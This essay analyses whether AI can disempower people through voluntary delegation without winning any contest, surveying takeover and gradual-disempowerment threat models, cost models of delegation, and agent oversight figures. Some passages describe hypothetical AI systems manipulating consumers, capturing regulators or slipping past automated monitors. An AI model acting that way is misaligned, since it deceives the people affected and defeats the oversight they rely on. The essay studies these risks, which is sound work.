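# Whether voluntary delegation to AI removes the need to win any contest

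## The objection that AI cannot beat human opponents, and the reply that it need not

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar catastrophe scenario, in which an AI system with its own aims outmanoeuvres people and quickly takes control. Sceptics doubt the familiar scenario because people would fight back and AI would have to beat them. Writers on gradual disempowerment reply that there may be no fight. They expect firms and governments to hand over control because doing so benefits them.

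A contest is a situation in which one party gets what it wants only by outdoing an opponent who adapts to it. Haggling with a car dealer is a contest because the dealer changes the offer in response to the buyer, whereas checking the weather forecast is not, because the weather doesn't react. Adversarial skill is the ability to do well in contests, whether in bargaining, fraud, litigation, politics, hacking or war. A dealer uses it to tell whether a buyer really intends to leave, but a mechanic can be excellent at repairing engines without it. Delegation means giving an AI system authority to decide or act without a person approving each step. For example, a shopkeeper can let software reorder stock and pay suppliers overnight without anyone having to outwit the shopkeeper.

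### The contest objection

Stated as premises, the objection runs:

1. People lose control to AI only if some AI system pursues aims that they oppose.
2. People who oppose those aims will resist, change their methods as they learn, and use AI tools of their own.
3. The AI system therefore gets its way only by winning contests against well-equipped people, over years and among many actors.
4. In contests of that length and size, a superior ability to process information gives only a small advantage.
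5. An AI system would therefore probably not win them, and a catastrophe of this kind is unlikely.

Barak and Edelman give the fullest statement of this view in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. The two computer scientists wrote in the period of GPT-3, an early large language model, so their remarks about what AI can do are out of date, though much of their reasoning can stand without them. They accept that a future AI system may far outperform all people in many fields, and that an AI able to carry out strategies over years may exist. They also expect AI to surpass people at hacking and marketing. But they deny that such a system would have a decisive advantage in the long struggle that taking over the world would require.

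Barak and Edelman's objection depends on how far ahead a plan must look. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge for a given load and choosing shares for next week are short-term goals in their sense, since one can judge the result on its own merits. Raising a company's market value over a decade is a long-term goal, and so is world conquest. They compare long-term strategy with weather forecasting. An elaborate model predicts the next few days much better than a simple one, but further out the errors grow until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb that takes little skill to apply. They think companies and countries are similarly unpredictable, because large numbers of people who are themselves hard to predict interact in them. A plan built from branching moves and countermoves, like a chess computer's, would be far less useful for a company or country than in chess.

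As evidence, Barak and Edelman use scores from Swedish army entrance examinations, taken from Dal Bó and colleagues. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned roughly three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if information processing decided who succeeds as a leader, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers. This is weak support, because small differences among people are a poor guide to a system far outside the human range, and a board may choose a chief executive for reasons other than how well that person would run the firm.

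Barak and Edelman also argue that it is hard to train AI for long tasks. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its actions, but a reward may come only after many steps. If each of H steps has a probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H. With p at 1 percent and H at 500, that chance is below 1 percent, so the system rarely gets a reward to learn from. The difficulty is real, but they judged how much it matters in practice when reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games, and that judgement is a poor guide to later systems.

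The most important part of Barak and Edelman's case for delegation is their comparison of an AI that plans for the long term with people who have short-term AI for engineering, analysis and defence, rather than with unassisted people. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They argue that people would lose control only if, in several key domains, AI with long-term goals were the only powerful kind, so that a company or country that restricted itself to short-term AI suffered a severe competitive disadvantage.

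Barak and Edelman doubt that this condition will hold. Engineers may be able to extract useful short-term components from a long-term system. Checking a solution is also generally easier than finding it, so an AI adviser could explain a proposal to people who would never have thought of it. For example, a board can understand why an adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. But the board would have to trust an AI chief executive blindly if the AI's strategy had no short explanation and worked only when followed to the end. Barak and Edelman think experienced boards are unlikely to do this.

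Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and a computer used to beat computers alone at chess. But no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the arrival of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, presumably because the human had become superfluous. This gives some reason to doubt that people using AI could keep up with AI acting alone. Barak and Edelman would answer that chess has fixed rules and a short horizon. A reader commented on their essay that an AI needs a large advantage in only one kind of strategy, whereas they have to show that no such strategy exists. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether running a company is more like chess or the weather, and neither analogy settles that question.

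Barak's emphasis seems to have shifted since. According to the later blog post *Being Against Handoverism*, he wants people to keep control with the help of AI monitoring but thinks they will fail on the current path.

The objection as he and Edelman first stated it also leaves room for this reply. In their version, the outcome depends on whether an organisation does better when it leaves strategy to AI. If it does, its board has a motive to delegate without any AI having to defeat a board member.

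### The delegation argument

Someone who makes the delegation argument can grant everything that Barak and Edelman claim about long-horizon strategy. The quarrel is with the assumption that people will resist, and will do so in time. As premises, the argument runs:

1. Economies, states and cultures at present serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
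3. Firms, governments and individuals gain by replacing people with AI, and those who decline lose ground.
4. As the replacement proceeds, people lose both the deliberate and the built-in means of keeping these systems in their service.
5. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
6. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since wealth buys policy and policy protects wealth.
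7. People can therefore lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes although no AI has seized power.

Kulveit and colleagues open with six of these claims and make the other, about the gains from replacement, when they discuss the economy, culture and the state. The new part of their argument concerns the influence people have because institutions need them. Labour receives about 60 percent of American national income and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so the economy serves people largely because they do the work and spend their wages. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and officials and police can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them. They think a state living on the profits of AI would be in a similar position.

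In their account, managers hand over decisions about investment, supply and hiring because a firm that insists on close human oversight would fall behind faster rivals. AI systems can also be copied for the price of computing power, and they are exempt from the payroll taxes and safety rules that apply to human staff. Once managers expect a task to be automated, they stop training people for it, which makes the next replacement easier. Governments hand over administration, policing and defence to keep up with other states, to cut costs, and because automated officials do not build power bases of their own as long as the government can control them. Private individuals turn to AI for company and advice because it can be patient when other people are not.

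Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells the same kind of story through one industry after another. Technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff, so they automate most of their own jobs. Firms that don't automate begin to fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start to trade mainly with one another and with robotic manufacturers, until they form what Critch calls a production web, which needs nothing from firms outside it. The workers leave with generous retirement packages. The companies keep selling cheap goods, but their actual aims are hidden in software that someone once tuned for productive business practice. Eventually they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines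 do not.

In Critch's variations on the story, engineers automate their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed as in the earlier version. The outcome is the same because the pressure to produce does not depend on who takes which step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if one member wanders off. The comparison clarifies what he means, but it cannot show that real economies behave this way, and his stories illustrate a mechanism he finds plausible.

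In Part I of his essay, the alignment researcher Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a less visible transfer. Companies, investors, police forces and legislatures use machine learning to pursue what they can measure, because trial and error works well on measurable goals. It is easier to lower the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help that voter work out whom to support. People at first notice when the measure and the purpose come apart, and they correct the measure. As the systems grow more complex the correcting also becomes too hard for human reasoning, and people automate it too. Nobody need ever have given an AI a seat in government for measurable targets to end up steering society. (The rest of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves.)

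In all three accounts, no opponent appears where one might be expected. Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment can follow from people and institutions pursuing local incentives, without any deliberate scheme by AI systems. In Critch's story, managers automate their own jobs, and abundant cheap goods make it nearly impossible to show a court that consumers have suffered harm. Christiano expects no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, similarly argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that each act of delegation may make sense and that the total "might not even feel like a loss".

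How plausible this calm is depends on how much people lose. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even grow richer, through shares, state redistribution or a basic income, but they have less and less say in economic decisions. Elections continue but decide little. They compare the future of human culture to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art reaches more people than before but who have little influence within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Automated firms outbid them for land and energy, or markets stop maintaining the supply chains they depend on, and the state may come to treat its citizens as a nuisance to be managed.

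People who have lost influence but remain comfortable have little reason to revolt and may not notice the loss, while people whose food supply is failing have every reason to revolt. A lack of resistance is therefore much more plausible in the relative case, and anyone who predicts the absolute case must explain why people did not act earlier or could not act later. Critch's answer is that by the time people agree on the danger, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on those companies to live.

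### A weak and a strong reading

"AI need not win" can mean two things. On the weak reading, no AI system has to defeat humanity in a confrontation. On the strong reading, no party has to win any contest at any stage. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explains gradual disempowerment with an invented company, Hammer Co., whose head likes the workers and would rather keep them. A competitor buys robots that make hammers more cheaply, and since most customers care only about the price, Hammer Co. must do the same or close. The example fits the weak reading, because the robots contribute speed and low cost but no adversarial skill, and they don't trick or threaten anybody. It doesn't fit the strong reading, because the competitor has outdone Hammer Co. in a contest between two firms.

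Proponents mostly assert the weak reading. Jay Chooi, who heads a company that measures robotics capabilities, told CBS News that AI could take over "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". The strong reading is harder to find in the sources, because their scenarios repeatedly include opponents. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist automation to be displaced by those who do not. They also expect companies to spend their growing wealth on swaying policy and public opinion, and they think a state with advanced AI might foresee and suppress unrest. In Critch's stories, automated companies negotiate more inventively than others, which is an adversarial skill, and in one version governments leave the production web running because closing it would mean civil war. Christiano goes further. In his scenario, profit-seeking corporations eventually manipulate consumers and capture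 regulators, and human reasoning cannot keep up with deception that improves by trial and error.

In the comments under Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that its wording misleads people into thinking that no robot armies seize control, when in the end AI systems hold the military force and humanity cannot take it back. Christiano agreed that he had been unclear about the end state, but he still expected failure to come before machines could defeat a united humanity, since "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". He did not regard robot armies as a near-term concern for Part I, because he thought people could probably build systems that avoid overt killing even while humans lose control. His answer supports only the weak reading, because a quick or lopsided struggle, or one against a divided opponent, is still a contest.

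Some people would knowingly hand over control to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many in San Francisco's AI circles see yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. This is her impression after three weeks in the city, not a survey finding. It describes the case closest to the strong reading, in which the people in charge want the transfer. But the wishes of those who build AI do not bind everyone else. *Being Against Handoverism* records objections from within the field, including one from the AI safety researcher Jan Leike.

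If the strong reading is true, the contest objection fails completely, because an AI's weakness against opponents cannot matter where nobody needs to beat an opponent. If only the weak reading is true, the objection can no longer assume a war between AI and humanity, but it keeps some force wherever a smaller contest remains and the AI's own skill affects who wins. The following sections therefore test the strong reading at each step: the decision to delegate, exploitation by outsiders, competition between organisations, political resistance, the owners' hold on their systems, and the attempt to take control back. For each step, they examine whether somebody must win a contest, who that is, and whether the AI's adversarial skill makes a difference.

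## How authority passes to AI one decision at a time

A company can hand its purchasing over to AI without ever deciding to. At first the software compares suppliers and recommends one, and a buyer reads the comparison and places the order. Then the software fills in the order, and the buyer only approves it. If the approvals come to seem like a formality, the company may let the software order by itself and have someone check a sample of orders each month. After a few uneventful months, the company may drop that check too. By then the software has probably also begun to discard unsuitable suppliers before anyone sees their names.

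| Stage | What the AI system does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends a course of action | Whether to follow it or look elsewhere |
| Action with approval | Prepares an action and waits | Whether this action goes ahead |
| Action with review afterwards | Acts and keeps a record | Whether to reverse the action, if that is still possible, and whether to change the system's instructions |
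| Action without review | Acts | The system's purpose, budget and limits, and whether to keep it |
| Control over options | Selects the possibilities that reach a person | Which of the remaining options to take |

As long as the software only advises or waits for approval, a person still decides every step. Delegation begins when an order goes out before anyone has looked at it. Control over options is at the bottom of the table, but it can start much earlier. Software that reduces forty suppliers to a shortlist of three has rejected thirty-seven without anyone's approval, even if a person then chooses freely among the three.

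People can also keep approving an AI's decisions but stop checking them carefully. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. They argue that people may pay less attention when an agent keeps asking them to approve its actions. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it is plausible, since a buyer who receives 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

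In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because approvers who reject one proposal in a thousand may be attentive people with excellent software or inattentive people with poor software. An audit can help distinguish the two. If 2 percent of the proposals turn out to be wrong, approvers who rejected 0.1 percent caught at most one error in twenty.

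Human approval also takes time, and the delay matters more as AI gets faster. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much code at Anthropic, the company that makes it, that human review has become the constraint. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, under which the slowest remaining part of a process limits the gain from speeding up another part. A manager can hire more reviewers, accept the delay, let software do the reviewing, or review less. The last two options hand over authority without any AI system having to persuade anyone.

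An AI system trying to get a bad order past an alert buyer at the approval stage would be in a contest, because it would have to deceive someone who learns from earlier tricks. But a bad order can get through just as easily when the buyer is tired, without the system having to outwit anyone.

### When delegation pays

Suppose that the company simply compares costs. Let *s* be what it saves per decision by using AI instead of staff, *e* the extra cost of ordinary errors, and *x* the exploitation loss, which is what outsiders take by tricking or outbargaining the AI beyond what they would have taken from staff. The company gains from delegating when

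*s* − *e* − *x* > 0.

Suppose a company makes 100,000 purchasing decisions a year. A decision costs $12 when staff make it and $1 when AI does, so *s* is $11. The AI's additional mistakes, such as wrong quantities and duplicate orders, cost an average of $2 per decision. If outsiders don't exploit the system, *x* is zero and the company gains $9 per decision, or $900,000 a year.

The core of the delegation argument is that this calculation involves no contest. The software doesn't need to bluff or see through a bluff. Doubt that AI could ever outwit a purchasing manager is no reason to think the manager won't switch it on. In this example, the software's weakness against opponents matters only through *x*, and the company still gains as long as *x* stays below $9.

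The company can apply the same reasoning to each human check. Suppose that approving an order takes $4 of a buyer's time and prevents three-quarters of the extra errors, leaving $0.50 of the original $2. Reviewing an order afterwards also costs $4, but the reviewer looks at only one order in twenty and comes too late to undo anything. With these further invented figures, the costs per decision are:

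| Arrangement | AI | Human checking | Extra errors | Total | Yearly gain over staff alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts with approval | $1.00 | $4.00 | $0.50 | $5.50 | $650,000 |
| AI acts, with review of one order in twenty | $1.00 | $0.20 | $2.00 | $3.20 | $880,000 |
| AI acts without review | $1.00 | $0 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $900,000 |

Most of the gain comes while a person still approves every order. Dropping approval also saves money, because each check costs $4 and prevents only $1.50 of errors. The remaining review costs $20,000 a year, and the company has a reason to keep it only if what the reviewers learn prevents at least that much in later errors. If the software improves at ordinary work, each check will prevent even less, and the company will have less reason to pay for human review.

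Rare disasters are easy to miss in an average. If one decision in 50,000 is a $500,000 mistake, the average error cost rises by $10 per decision, and the gain of $9 becomes a loss of $1. A sensible company would then keep people in charge of orders above a certain size and delegate the rest.

Error costs also depend on the task. In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. *Our latest work*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists a November 2026 test in which Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that lead its capability index. The result is a reason to expect substantial error costs on such work, but it does not show that delegation would lose money, because a system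 that falls short of that standard may still be worth using at a twelfth of the price.

Cost savings matter much less at the top of a company. A board deciding whether to buy a rival for $500 million might save $100,000 in staff time by leaving the decision to AI, but a one-percentage-point difference in the chance of wasting the whole sum is worth $5 million. The board would therefore delegate only if it believed the AI's judgement was at least about as good as its own, and it has few similar cases by which to judge this. Barak and Edelman's doubt that experienced boards would blindly trust an AI chief executive is much more persuasive for decisions like this than for routine purchases. Still, 100,000 routine purchases determine which suppliers a company depends on, so they may set part of its strategy without the board ever discussing them.

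The calculation includes only the effects on the company. The buyers lose their jobs, and people in general lose some influence, but the company bears neither loss.

A contest may also take place before the company makes its calculation. The firm selling the software profits if the company underestimates *e*, and the two will haggle over the price. But human salespeople can do this work, so software that is bad at bargaining may still sell well.

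### RAND's model of collective decisions

The purchasing example has a single decision-maker. In groups that decide jointly, such as committees, cabinets and electorates, authority can shift even when nobody hands over a whole decision. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) describes such shifts using social choice theory, the mathematics of how a group combines its members' preferences into one decision.

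Moon and Boudreaux's model uses decisive coalitions. In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive for a choice between two options if the group adopts the option that all the coalition's members prefer, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority, for example, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux propose to measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

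AI can change these measures in three ways. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If two members leave the committee and nobody replaces them because software now does their work, any two of the remaining three can decide, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three.

In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. If they hold two of the five seats on a body that decides by majority, only one of the ten possible three-member majorities consists entirely of people. If they hold three seats, they can decide everything without human support, provided they agree.

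An AI system can control the agenda without having a vote, because it affects which options people see. Social choice theorists have long known how much agenda control can matter, since whoever sets the order of votes can determine the winner. Suppose that, from best to worst, a mayor ranks three plans A, B, C, a treasurer ranks them B, C, A, and an engineer ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If they vote first between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If they vote first between A and B, A wins and then loses to C.

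If the three people see what the order does and change their votes to counter it, whoever sets the agenda has to outthink them. If they accept the order that the software proposes, there is no contest. The software doesn't need an aim of its own to influence the choice. For example, a filter that uses last year's prices will leave out the supplier that has just become cheap.

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about the options the AI has excluded. He writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, since he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

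Moon and Boudreaux show formally that these changes can end in a state where a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They treat this state as the point after which the changes cannot be reversed, and they propose monitoring how close an institution has come to it.

As stated, the condition describes how concentrated power is but not who holds it. A human dictator would satisfy it. So would a committee that can act only when every member agrees, because the whole committee is then the only decisive coalition. The result therefore bears on AI only when combined with the measure of who belongs to the coalition. A mathematical end state also can't show whether real institutions are moving towards it, or how quickly. Counting coalitions before and after a change doesn't show whether anyone fought over the change.

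Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. Such a rule would address disenfranchisement and enfranchisement directly. It would do less about agenda control, because an all-human committee meets the minimum even if software wrote its list of options.

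### How much people have delegated so far

How much work AI does is different from how much it decides, and most published figures measure the work. An AI system may write every word of a contract that a lawyer then signs or rejects. Another may only release payments, which takes almost no work but carries a good deal of authority.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced an index of how much of the company's own AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

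Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic placed 26 percent of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based its estimates on internal work records, including Slack messages. AI either collaborated with people or led in more than 90 percent of the work. Anthropic found no work at AL5, where an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without a person.

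These are a company's ratings of its own product. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Even if the ratings are accurate, the rise to 26 percent is mainly a rise in delegated tasks. A person still supplies the prompt and supervises the work.

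METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the speedup comes from their use of AI as a research assistant. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

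ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. One of them, in his summary, is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

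Anthropic's figures on oversight are better evidence about authority than its index is. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, analysing more than a billion decisions that month and blocking about one in 47,000. Another system examined records of the agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those went to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two records per thousand, which implies that the system examined 50 to 100 million records a week and that one in every one or two million went to a person.

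Every action therefore needed approval, but software gave it. The company delegates on a large scale, even though it finds no fully autonomous work in its own R&D. The 50 escalated cases understate human oversight, since the staff who assign work to agents presumably look at many of the results. The low blocking rate could be due to well-behaved agents or a lenient monitor. An agent with aims of its own would have to get past the monitor, which could be a contest, but an agent that does what its users asked faces no such obstacle.

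*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of what AI can do may not reflect how much work companies automate. Among other measures, it proposes tracking the share of AI R&D spending that goes to capital, largely computing power, rather than to labour. This would be harder to inflate than a self-rating, but a laboratory could spend nearly everything on computers and still have people make every important decision. According to EconoTimes, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's role in major corporate decisions and its use in policy and legal processes, which would come closer to measuring authority.

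Outside the AI companies, evidence about authority is thinner. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) report on a study they led at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Their team interviewed managers, workers and the technical staff who build AI applications. Across the applications they examined, people moved from carrying out a task to supervising it. Some customer service representatives, for instance, stopped talking to customers and began overseeing a bot that did. Armstrong and Shah compare them to machinists who once operated a mill by hand and later watched it run a computer program.

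"Supervising" can mean having quite different amounts of authority. A representative who must approve each reply before it goes out still decides what the customer reads, while one who watches twenty conversations at once can only step in after something has gone wrong. The study gives some reason to doubt that the technology alone determines which arrangement a company uses, since the companies differed considerably in how they used it and Armstrong and Shah think employers have substantial discretion. It does not show a general move from approval to later review.

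The companies' most mature projects addressed problems the companies were already trying to solve before generative AI arrived. These projects combined generative AI with other technologies and often needed support and feedback from experts close to the work. The purchasing example leaves out the cost of this work. If setting up the system cost $2 million, the company would need more than two years of $900,000 annual gains to recover it.

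Surveys of AI use cover many more people and firms but show even less about authority. Armstrong and Shah cite a finding that about half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. A shop would answer yes whether it has AI write its advertisements or lets AI choose its suppliers. A rise in the number of firms answering yes may therefore mean that more firms are delegating decisions to AI, or only that more are using it for drafting.

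Laboratories can look more closely because they hold records of what users ask for. For its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised conversations from November 2025, including how much autonomy the user had given Claude. Just over half of the conversations on Anthropic's consumer service were what it calls augmentation, in which a person and Claude work on something together. Automated use dominated when businesses and developers connected their own software to Claude. One would expect this difference if delegation happens mostly inside organisations' systems rather than in chat windows. But a program that sends Claude a document to summarise counts as automated use even if an employee reads every summary before acting on it.

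Anthropic also studied about 400,000 interactive sessions of its programming agent, Claude Code, from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. These sessions are useful for learning how people direct an agent, but they are a poor guide to agents that run with nobody present, where the user has given up the most authority.

Anthropic's choice of data can also distort the picture of how people use AI in their private lives. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) describes the AI Observatory, an independent project that combined seven datasets of conversations whose participants had consented. Its researchers examined 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people and found that the filter Anthropic uses to select work-related use would remove 48 percent of the material, including a disproportionate share of personal and sensitive uses. A study of work would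 therefore miss people who let a chatbot settle a family dispute or choose a medical treatment, who have perhaps handed over more authority than people who let it format a spreadsheet.

Some governments have given AI a formal position. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. An adviser without a vote is not enfranchised in Moon and Boudreaux's sense, but it could gain control of the agenda if ministers began working from its list of options.

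In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement. He said that decisions on public tenders would pass to it step by step. How much authority Diella has depends on whether an official can refuse an award before the state signs the contract, and on how often officials do so. Companies that bid for Albanian contracts also have an incentive to learn how the system selects winners.

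## What weakness against opponents costs those who delegate

The purchasing company can switch on its software without winning any contest, but once the software places orders, it deals with people who want the company's money. A supplier may notice that the software accepts any quote below last year's price and start quoting one cent below. A fraudster may invoice the company for goods that nobody ordered, see the software reject the invoice, and send a more convincing one. A competitor may bid up the materials that the software always buys on the same day of the month. These people are opponents in a contest because they adapt to what the software does. After delegation, the AI takes over these contests from human buyers.

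### How exploitation changes the calculation

The exploitation loss *x* depends on how often outsiders try something, how often they succeed, and how much a success costs the company:

*x* = attempt rate × success rate × damage per success.

In the invented example, AI saved $11 per decision and its ordinary errors cost $2, for a gain of $9. Now suppose outsiders try to cheat the software in 1 percent of its decisions, succeed in 30 percent of those attempts, and take $2,000 each time they succeed. For simplicity, assume human buyers would have fallen for none of these tricks. Cheating then costs the company 0.01 × 0.30 × $2,000, or $6 per decision, and its gain falls to $3. If word spreads that the software is easy to cheat and attempts rise to 2 percent of decisions, the company loses an average of $3 per decision.

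| Decisions in which someone tries to cheat | Exploitation loss per decision | Company's gain per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1.20 | $7.80 |
| 1% | $6 | $3 |
| 1.5% | $9 | $0 |
| 2% | $12 | −$3 |

Opponents differ from ordinary errors because success leads them to try more often. Software that orders the wrong quantity once in fifty orders doesn't do so more often because earlier mistakes went unnoticed. But a supplier who has fooled the software once will probably try again, and may tell others. With a 30 percent chance of taking $2,000, an attempt is worth $600 on average, so it is worth making for anyone who values the trouble and risk at less than that. If the success rate fell to 2 percent, an attempt would be worth $40, and a fraudster who needed $100 worth of forged documents would stop trying. Making the software harder to fool therefore reduces losses by lowering both the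 number of attempts and the share that succeed.

A trial can therefore also mislead the company. During a quiet first month, before suppliers have learned how the software reacts, attempts to exploit it may occur in only 0.2 percent of decisions, and the company would expect to gain $7.80 per decision. If the company then gives the software all 100,000 yearly decisions and attempts rise to 2 percent, it loses $300,000 a year.

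A company in that position can keep the AI and have human buyers approve every order, rather than going back to human buyers entirely. Approval cost $4 per order and prevented only $1.50 of ordinary errors. But suppose the buyers also stop half of the successful tricks when attempts are at 2 percent. Approval then saves another $6 per order, and the company gains $0.50 per order instead of losing $3. So exploitation can make a company return to an earlier stage of delegation without giving up AI.

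A thousand companies may use the same AI model and so share its blind spots, whereas two human buyers rarely have the same one. A fraudster can buy access to that model, practise in private until a trick works, and then use the trick on all of the companies in one afternoon.

### Zillow and the sellers who knew more

Buying by algorithm can lose a company money even when nobody tricks the algorithm. In the best-known case, Zillow, an American property website, used an algorithm to help it make quick cash offers for houses, which it then repaired and resold. It closed the programme in November 2021, after writing down the value of its houses by about $304 million in one quarter, because it had paid more for many of them than it expected to get back.

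Companies that use algorithms to value and buy houses, known as iBuyers, are exposed to adverse selection, because the people who accept an offer tend to be those for whom it is too generous. Suppose two houses look identical in the algorithm's data and are both valued at $400,000. One has a damp basement and is worth $370,000, while the other has a new kitchen and is worth $430,000. The valuations are right on average, but if the company offers $390,000 for each house, only the owner of the damp one accepts, and the company loses $20,000 on its one purchase. That owner needs no skill at bargaining or deceit, only knowledge of the damp, which a buyer who visited the house might have smelled.

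Buchak, Matvos and colleagues described the problem in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (2020), eleven months before Zillow gave up. They studied iBuyers' purchases between 2013 and 2018 and found that these companies resold houses quickly and earned a spread of about 5 percent, which leaves little room for overpaying. A fast offer attracts sellers who need cash, but a company that buys quickly learns less about features that an algorithm captures badly. Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, also trace the weakness to missing information, because without a thorough inspection the company has to rely on what sellers report about their own houses.

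It is unclear how much of Zillow's loss came from adverse selection. The company blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, and a bad forecast would have hurt it even if sellers had known no more than it did. The two causes also reinforce each other, because owners are quickest to accept an offer when the forecast is too high. The losses did not end this kind of delegation, since Opendoor, a competitor, kept buying houses after Zillow stopped.

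Sellers' private knowledge of their houses helped confine iBuyers to certain markets. iBuyers bought mainly in places such as Phoenix, Atlanta and Las Vegas, where, as Matvos told Vanek Smith and Ma on American public radio, many houses are standardised and fall within a narrow price range. An algorithm can price such houses well, so their owners have less private knowledge to use against it. Buchak and colleagues suggest a similar reason why dealers have long handled a larger share of used cars than of used houses: cars are more alike and easier to price.

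### Shopkeepers and service bots

Anthropic ran a more direct test in Project Vend, which it set up with the company Andon Labs. A version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, finding suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers over the office messaging system. In the first phase, it was good at some of the work that involves no opponent. Anthropic reported, for example, that Claude quickly found two sellers when someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk. But it lost money over time, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

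Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) and gave the agent better tools, including a display of what each item had cost and a way to collect payment before ordering. The company also required the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. A second agent, acting as chief executive, had to approve financial decisions, and discounts fell by about 80 percent. But this agent ran on the same underlying model as the first and shared its weakness. It granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

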